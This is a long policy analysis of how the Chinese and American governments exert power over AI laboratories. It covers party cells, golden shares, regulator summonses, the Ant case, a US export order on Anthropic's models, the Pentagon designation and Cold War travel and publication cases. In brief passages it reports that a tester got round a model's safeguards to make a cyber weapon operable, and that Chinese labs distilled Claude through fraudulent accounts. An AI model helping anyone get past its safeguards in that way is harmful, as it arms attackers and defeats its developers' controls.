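Estimates of how many private firms have a party organisation vary widely. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* uses an official survey of 3,973 firms, in which 48.3% had one in 2018, up from 35.6% in 2012. Another estimate puts the share at 73% in 2017. The survey seems more reliable, because its questions have stayed similar for many years. Among the 500 biggest private firms, the share was much higher, at 92.4%.

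Von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, reports that experts estimate close to 100% of technology companies have party cells, and that private companies have 1.6 million cells in total. Chinascope cites official figures with the same total for enterprises of all kinds, so the private total is probably lower.

Alibaba had about 200 party cells with more than 7,000 members by 2018. No comparable public account of DeepSeek or Moonshot seems to exist. If party membership among DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees matched the national rate of 6.6%, eight or nine of them would be members, easily enough to form a cell. This estimate does not show what such a cell would do.

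### Whether party organisations change decisions

In September 2023, managers at four private companies in Guangdong, a southern province known for its liberal economic policies, described their party organisations to visiting researchers. At CVTE, an electronics maker, about 1,700 of 6,000 employees were party members. The head of human resources sat on the seven-person party committee, and the party secretary was also the company's chief strategic resources officer. But neither the chief executive nor any board member was on the committee.

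The internet company NetEase had 1,331 party members among its 30,000 employees, and its party secretary was one of twelve vice presidents. Its director of public affairs said the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. But during two party congresses, a team guided by the party committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions. At Lion TCR, a small biotechnology company, the chief executive called the committee's function "symbolic". The fourth company, a family tourism business, used its party organisation mainly for study sessions and events.

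Four companies in one province are a small sample, and managers may well play down the party's role because the subject is so sensitive. The NetEase example is still useful because the party committee intervened in what the public would read, which the party cares about a great deal, while the company denied that the committee had any say in the rest of the business.

The party's role varies widely among listed private companies. In 58.4% of them, at least one member of the party organisation sits on the board, the supervisory board or the management team. Nearly half had written the party into their charters by 2022, up from 5% in 2018. About 82% of those used the standard wording from the Company Law, and the rest gave the party more extensive powers.

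Statistical studies have found that private firms with party organisations give more to charity, offer better social insurance and score higher on measures of innovation. These are correlations, and large, successful firms are more likely to have an active party organisation in the first place. The studies also don't test whether a party secretary can stop a training run or steer a laboratory away from a line of research, and nobody seems to have studied that at an AI company.

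### Special management shares and state money

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state-held stake that carries unusual rights. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* traces the system to a 2017 order from the Cyberspace Administration to internet news providers. A year earlier, China's media regulator had advised state investors to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

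On 4 January 2023, an entity under the Cyberspace Administration's investment fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the deal said it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The same fund had already taken 1% of a ByteDance unit in Beijing and put Wu Shugang, an official who had overseen online comments at the internet regulator, on the unit's board. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times, reports that Wu had a say in business strategy, investment and mergers as well as content.

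These are considerable powers for a 1% stake, but few AI laboratories appear to be subject to them. Von Carnap lists confirmed golden shares in eight companies or their subsidiaries, most of them in news, video or social media. The list does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax. The state fund has also invested in SenseTime, an AI company, but Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* says that most of the fund's more than 40 investments do not appear to be golden shares.

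ByteDance matters most here because it is both a media company and a leading AI laboratory. A director with a say in strategy and investment could in principle object to an AI project that the unit with the state shareholder runs or funds. None of the published accounts describes Wu doing so.

State money can also bring influence without special rights. Blanchette (2020), in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*, points to government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries officials want to develop. A local government fund joined a 440 million yuan funding round for Lion TCR, and the company's chief executive gave this as one reason for choosing Guangzhou. DeepSeek's backers include a national AI fund. A start-up that expects to need more money has good reason to listen to such an investor, but the investor also loses money if the company does badly.

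### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law gives the state its broadest claim on private firms. It requires "any organisation and citizen" to "support and cooperate in national intelligence work", in the translation used by the Lowy Institute's *How the state runs business in China*. A senior American counterintelligence official has cited the law as a reason Chinese companies' relations with their government differ from those of Western companies.

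The article applies to DeepSeek as much as to a state bank, and to individual researchers as well as their employers. An intelligence agency could presumably use it to ask for a user's chat records or for early access to a model. It might also support the demand that researchers describe the people they met abroad, although press reports of those briefings don't mention a law. The company would have to keep the request secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that agencies don't make such requests.

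But Article 7 requires help only with intelligence work. It doesn't give officials a general power to run a laboratory, so a ministry that wanted Moonshot to abandon a training method or withhold a model would need some other authority. Commentators overstate the article's reach when they cite it as proof that the party controls everything a company does.

### Licences and summonses

Licensing has had a clearer effect on how laboratories build models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion or damages the national image. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) explains that companies must therefore keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter what their models produce. The regulator can check compliance by asking a chatbot about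 Tiananmen. Checking whether a laboratory has stopped a dangerous experiment would be much harder, because the evidence stays inside the company.

The Cyberspace Administration uses these powers on the leading laboratories. On 6 July 2026 it announced the results of the first phase of an investigation into AI services. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (the company behind MiniMax) and classifies the case under content moderation.

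Regulators also summon companies for talks, which are quicker than formal proceedings and need no court. Von Carnap counts 1,998 such talks in the first 500 days after the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, or about four a day. The number reached 11,159 in 2024, about 30 a day. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that regulators summoned 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. The apparent fall may only reflect a different way of counting. Regulators fined about one operator for every eleven platforms they summoned, so most companies probably change their behavior, or promise to, before officials punish them.

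Officials also hold confidential "tea chats" with executives. These chats appear in no statistics, and officials could easily use one to instruct an executive to delay a model or cancel a trip.

### How officials stopped Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, shows what can happen when a company misjudges the authorities. It ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In autumn 2020 it was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for some $34 billion, then the largest share sale in history, at a valuation of more than $300 billion. The securities regulator approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October. Three days later Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation.

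| Date | Measure | Cost or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2020 | Four regulators summon Ma and two Ant executives | The Shanghai exchange later cites the meeting as a reason to stop the sale |
| 3 November 2020 | The exchange suspends the listing, two days before trading | Ant loses about $34 billion in planned funds |
| April 2021 | The competition regulator fines Alibaba in a separate case | 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion |
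| April 2021 | Financial regulators order Ant to restructure | Ant must become a financial holding company under central bank supervision |
| January 2023 | Ant announces a change in its voting structure | Ma gives up control |
| July 2023 | Financial regulators fine Ant | 7.1 billion yuan, or nearly $1 billion |

In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than before the suspension. Part of that loss came from a general fall in Chinese technology shares. Regulators had a legitimate reason to act, because banks carried most of the risk on the loans Ant arranged. But the banks carried that risk on 21 October too, and the timing strongly suggests that the speech mattered.

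Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, according to von Carnap, and regained favour in state media only in early 2025. Governments outside China also put sudden pressure on technology companies, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, but few democratic governments could push a founder out of public life.

Alibaba already had its 200 party cells, and Ma was a party member, but neither prevented the confrontation. Financial regulators stopped the sale using their powers over a licensed industry. The state took its 1% stake in the Alibaba subsidiary more than two years later. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes such stakes as a gentler successor to the crackdown. It quotes the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who says earlier stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina came with vetoes over important decisions.

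The Ant case probably matters to AI research mainly because a founder who remembers it may well obey a hint that has no legal force. This effect is very hard to measure. The measures against Ant concerned lending, ownership and competition, and did not require officials to understand or supervise its engineers' work.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly began investigating whether sensitive user data from two leading AI laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had reached the American company Anthropic. On 10 September, Anthropic had published a 154-page report alleging that seven Chinese companies used its Claude models for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It said the companies had passed their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek,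 Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which followed Anthropic's report, cited people with knowledge of the matter.

According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, Anthropic alleged about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12 million by DeepSeek. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

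The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, apparently because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials questioned staff at both. By 22 September they had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented. No outcome seems to have become public since. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, adds that other Chinese AI companies had started their own audits, which suggests that an inquiry can change behaviour at companies it doesn't target. All of these accounts seem to depend on The Information's anonymous sources.

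If the reports are right, the regulator got seven private companies to answer its summons within twelve days. That speed is good evidence of its reach but weaker evidence of oversight, because the regulator seems to have acted on a document published by a foreign competitor.

Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a joint report in which the NSA, FBI and CISA alleged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of distillation by six companies, going back to at least late 2024. The agencies are hardly neutral, and their claim is hedged. If they are right, Chinese officials tolerated the practice until the exposure of user data became embarrassing. Otherwise, the regulator did not know what the country's best-known laboratories were doing with their customers' requests.

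The inquiry also seems to have been about data rather than research. A laboratory could satisfy the regulator and continue distillation by sending Claude questions written by its own staff.

### What limits the state's reach

Chinese agencies want different things from the same companies. The Cyberspace Administration is concerned with content and data, the Commerce Ministry with technology going abroad, and the NDRC with spreading AI through the economy. Around the time of the Commerce Ministry's talks on limiting the strongest models, state-aligned cybersecurity firms were urging Chinese laboratories to build models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A company under pressure from one agency may therefore find support in another, but it can't rely on that support. In the Ant case, the securities regulator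 that had approved the sale was one of the four regulators that summoned Ma twelve days later.

Local governments have mixed motives too. A city that has invested in a start-up wants it to succeed, and will probably hesitate to enforce a rule that drives away the company's staff or customers. Zhejiang's reported screening of DeepSeek's investors suggests that officials can control and protect a company at the same time. No province is known to have shielded an AI laboratory from a central order, though such protection would work best if it were kept secret.

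Companies based or listed abroad have more freedom. NetEase, listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Lion TCR, headquartered in Singapore, did not have to write the party into their charters. But moving abroad only partly protects a company from state control, as the exit ban on Manus's founders showed.

The laboratories also have some bargaining power. China has only a few companies that can train leading models, and shutting one down would damage an industry that the leadership wants to build. The ministries reportedly softened their draft export catalogue after companies objected. Alibaba and Ant were also national champions in 2020, yet officials still stopped Ant's share sale. They only had to instruct a stock exchange to do that, whereas stopping a line of AI research would require knowing that it existed, and for that they would depend largely on the company's own engineers.

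## American export controls and procurement powers used on AI firms

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and within hours the company had switched them off for everyone. No Chinese order to withhold a finished AI model has become public. The US order stretched export law, which until then had mostly governed goods, technical information and, since 2022, some Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers. Three and a half months before the order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

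### Controls on sharing knowledge and on work

Under the American deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A company in California that shows a Chinese engineer the controlled drawings for a chipmaking machine may therefore need the same licence it would need to send them to Shanghai. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. Whoever releases the information must get any licence required, so the engineer can travel and change jobs freely but may be excluded from some of the work.

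The rule doesn't cover most university research because the regulations exempt fundamental research. This means work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can therefore develop a training method for a conference paper without a licence. The exemption doesn't cover controlled information that someone brings into the project, and it offers little to a company that keeps its best methods secret. China's draft export catalogue would also exempt published work, but the American exemption already applies while the research is going on.

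On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its controls from information to people's work. Its new rule required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American product or technology was involved. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. The department published technical thresholds for advanced chips, such as at least 128 layers for flash memory. A wilful breach of the export laws can bring up to 20 years in prison.

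This part of the rule took effect on 12 October, five days after publication. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a flash memory maker in Wuhan. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and they had to find out whether they could legally stay in their jobs. A year later the department exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the restrictions then applied mainly to those employed by Chinese firms.

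Like Article 13 of China's Order No. 837, the rule restricts technical help but not travel. An American engineer could still fly to Wuhan, but could not service a covered machine there.

### The June order

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was a more specialised cybersecurity model for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

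A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government didn't publish the text or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such "is informed" letters are normally private. They immediately impose a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

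The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported capabilities partly support the second ground, but it knows of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person.

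The order's coverage of online access was also new. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted existing law already covered it. The American order went further on online access than China's later draft catalogue, which would not treat use of a model through an app or online service as an export.

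Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, considers the legal basis at least plausible, and that judgment carries some weight because of the earlier support for the company. The legal basis is clearest for controls on a model's parameters. Ordinary users never receive these, so a control on parameters alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. It might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

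The two sides disagreed about how serious that problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got around Fable's safeguards and made a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow workaround that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The evidence that would settle the dispute is not public. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes the order harder to explain by cyber risk alone.

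### What came back, and when

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the controls on Mythos 5, the more specialised model. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from its licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the June letter's controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

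By 1 July, the legal restrictions on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended, but only Fable 5 was open to the public. Anthropic announced that day that access to both models was restored, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports the global return of Fable 5. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* explains that Fable 5 became available worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with other companies' cloud services to follow, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Some of these organisations already had it back by then, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

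In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted by 9to5Mac. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases, which gave officials a say over models it had not yet built.

### A voluntary framework that few people can read

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced AI. Under its voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can check for dangerous cyber abilities (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Developers may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive the model first. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had until 1 August to design the framework and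 a classified process for testing models (okhodjaev, *The access list*). The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The Trump administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, which doesn't apply to open models once companies have released them. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

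*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that several steps together amount to licensing. Its author, Adam Conner, concedes that no single step does. First the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner (2026) makes the argument less fully in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, which asks which models the framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

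The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as creating an involuntary licensing regime in practice. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies get early access to the strongest models. In a reprint of that report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the government approves private releases.

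Conner is probably right that a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will find it hard to refuse a request from the same officials. But the evidence covers two companies over one summer. Conner is certain about what OpenAI learned from Anthropic's treatment, but this is an inference about motive, and OpenAI may also have thought a limited preview was sensible.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for the American framework, since an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and decisions that applicants can challenge. Outsiders can't read the American framework, whereas China's ministries put their draft export catalogue out for public comment.

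### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

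The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

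Some agencies stopped using Claude the same day. Anthropic received the formal letter only on 4 March, and saw the documents behind it only after it had sued. On the morning the letter arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator was still writing in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

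### Two courts, two answers

The California court blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August, it ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before acting. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum was important evidence because it attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

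In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. The majority found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also found the notice adequate, since the 2018 law allows a delay in urgent cases.

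The different laws explain part of the split. One applies to "an adversary", a poor description of an American company that argues about contract terms, while the other applies to "any person", which could well include such a company. But on free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The California ruling is more persuasive on motive because it rests on what officials wrote at the time. The California court also examined one of the refusals the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

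On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and no decision on the petition appears to have been made public since.

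### How the American measures compare

| | US-persons rule, 2022 | Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Testing framework, 2026 | Supply-chain designation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | In force five days after publication | Models off within hours | Up to 30 days of review before release | Some agencies stopped using Claude the same day |
| Publicity and reasons | Published rule with technical thresholds | Private letter; reasons emerged through public statements and the press | Order published, framework not | Announced on social media; supporting documents disclosed after Anthropic sued |
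| Route to court | Narrow | Narrow; a customer sued | Unclear, because participation is officially voluntary | Open; Anthropic sued in two courts |
| Outcome | Narrowed in 2023 | Withdrawn after 18 days | In use, text unpublished | Unlawful under one law, upheld under another |

The American government had broader legal powers than the usual contrast with China suggests. The 2018 supply chain law lets an official act first and give notice later when national security urgently requires it, much as Order No. 841 lets a Chinese ministry withhold its written reasons for an exit ban. The main difference is that an American company can make a judge examine the official's reasons. This protection is weaker for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. The customer that sued over the June letter, a legal technology firm with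 staff in Canada, therefore had to rely on arguments such as that the department had exceeded its powers.

The June order was also fast by Chinese standards, removing two products from the world market in an evening. Chinese regulators took ten days after Jack Ma's speech to stop Ant Group's share sale. American officials could act against Anthropic without owning shares in it or having a party organisation inside it. But their measures concerned its products, customers and contracts. None required the company to abandon a line of research or stopped its staff from travelling or publishing. American courts would probably have examined such restrictions far more strictly.

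Anthropic obeyed the export order at once, although it disputed the facts. But it publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms and kept its two restrictions. Few founders in China could refuse their government in public and expect to keep running their companies.

But the lawsuits did not undo all the damage. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a brief to the California court that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. The June controls ended before any reported ruling on the customer's lawsuit. A company losing sales every day may think it will lose less by promising to consult officials about its next model than by waiting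 for a ruling.

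## American court cases on scientists' travel and publication

No American court appears to have ruled on a travel or publication ban aimed at AI researchers. The closest precedents date from the Cold War, when the State Department refused passports to suspected Communists and the Justice Department tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Supreme Court's passport decisions are still good law, but the hydrogen-bomb case settled much less than its fame suggests.

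### Passports refused over beliefs

Rockwell Kent, an American artist, wanted to visit England and attend a meeting of the World Council of Peace in Helsinki. The Passport Office considered him a Communist and demanded a sworn statement about party membership, which he refused on principle to give. A 1952 law made it illegal to leave the country without a passport during a national emergency, and the emergency that President Truman had proclaimed during the Korean War was still in effect. Refusing a passport therefore worked much like an exit ban, at least for travel outside the Western Hemisphere.

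In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Kent. The majority held that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away without due process of law, or fair legal procedure. They wrote that a passport's "crucial function today is control over exit" and quoted a legal scholar's remark that scientists "gain greatly from consultations with colleagues in other countries".

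But the majority held only that Congress had never authorised the secretary of state to refuse passports over beliefs and associations. It did not decide how far Congress could restrict travel. The four dissenters read the history differently, pointing out that the State Department had refused passports to Communists on security grounds in the 1920s.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Dayton v. Dulles* for Weldon Dayton, a physicist who had been refused a passport to do experimental research in India. The State Department had cited his links to Communists and to suspected members of the Rosenberg spy ring, which passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The court rejected the refusal for the same reason as in Kent's case. The ruling gives scientists limited protection because the department had not relied on anything Dayton knew. Refusing a passport to someone with knowledge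 of secret research would have raised a different question.

### Whole groups and whole countries

Congress had passed a law that made it a crime for members of a registered Communist organisation to apply for or use a passport, but the law took effect only in 1961. The State Department then revoked the passports of Herbert Aptheker, who edited the Communist Party's theoretical journal, and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, who chaired the party.

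In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law. The majority objected that it treated every member as a danger to national security abroad, gave nobody a chance to show otherwise, and applied regardless of what members knew, how active they were, or why and where they were travelling. The law made it a crime for a member to apply for a passport to read rare manuscripts in Oxford, but not to go to Canada to plot against the United States. The government argued that the ban was at least reasonable for top party leaders, but the majority refused to rewrite the law to save it.

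A law that barred all leading AI researchers from travelling would have similar defects. It might still fare better in court, because the First Amendment protects the political association that Aptheker and Flynn would have had to give up to get their passports back, while an AI researcher's job has no comparable protection.

The government has more power to restrict travel to a particular country. The United States broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961 and stopped most Americans from going there. Louis Zemel asked to visit as a tourist, "to satisfy my curiosity about the state of affairs in Cuba", and sued when the State Department refused. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a Supreme Court majority upheld the restriction because it rested on foreign policy and applied to all citizens, whatever their beliefs. The majority accepted that the ban reduced the flow of information about Cuba,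 but called this "an inhibition of action" and ruled that it did not violate the right to free speech.

Under the Constitution, then, a ban on everyone's travel to China would probably be easier to defend than a ban on AI researchers' travel. But in 1978 Congress limited such restrictions to countries at war with the United States, places with armed hostilities, and places where travellers face imminent danger to their health or safety. A president would need a new statute to ban travel to China when none of these conditions applied.

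### One person's conduct

The passport power most relevant to a researcher with dangerous knowledge comes from the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer. In 1974 Agee announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and drive them out of the countries where they worked, and he later identified hundreds of people as CIA personnel. The State Department revoked his passport in December 1979 under a regulation on citizens whose activities abroad "are causing or are likely to cause serious damage" to national security or foreign policy.

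In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the revocation of Agee's passport. They distinguished his conduct from the beliefs at issue in the earlier cases. They also held that the government did not have to give him a hearing in advance, because a statement of reasons and the chance of a prompt hearing afterwards were enough. The State Department had offered to hold one on five days' notice in West Germany, where Agee lived.

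The American government could use the same regulation against an AI researcher who was helping a foreign military laboratory. This power is in one respect broader than the technology clause in China's Order No. 841, which requires a breach of some trade or technology rule, whereas Agee faced no criminal charge. But the American official has to predict serious damage, while the Chinese clause covers a breach that "may endanger" security. Agee was also entitled to be told the reasons for the decision, which a Chinese ministry can sometimes withhold.

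It is less clear how much evidence the government needs. Agee had conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that his campaign was causing serious damage, so the justices did not have to weigh disputed facts. The government had also rarely used the power. A lower court had found only one other revocation under the 1966 regulation, and five earlier refusals that even arguably rested on security or foreign policy. An engineer who merely knows a valuable training method and wants to attend a conference would be a much harder case for the government than Agee.

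### The hydrogen-bomb article

In late February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources, and the editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

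The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was "restricted data", the nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secret by default. They offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day and obtained a temporary order on 9 March, ten days after the department received the article.

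In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren weighed sworn statements from scientists on both sides about a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, stated for the government that the article's design ideas did not appear in the public literature. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from a magazine, since it takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article might save a medium-sized country from some false starts. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

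Warren still hoped to avoid a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, warning that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to report within ten days on what to delete. The two sides did not agree to this, and on 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial. To Warren's knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

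In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had declassified two government weapons reports by mistake, and the reports had been on open shelves for several years in the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one of them contained all three concepts the government wanted to protect. Warren refused, holding that the mistake had not legally placed the reports in the public domain. This reasoning is unconvincing as a matter of security, which depended on whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. Warren admitted that he could not tell.

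Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then wrote a letter to a senator with a diagram and a list of the bomb's key components, and copies reached several newspapers. The government got an order against the Daily Californian, a student paper in Berkeley, but the Madison Press Connection printed the letter on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. A federal appeals court cancelled the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

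The government had delayed one article by more than six months without keeping the information secret. The publicity may have helped spread the information, since Hansen and the newspapers took an interest partly because of the case. An injunction works best when only one person knows the secret and nobody else can work it out, which is rarely the case in a popular research field.

### Why the case set no binding precedent

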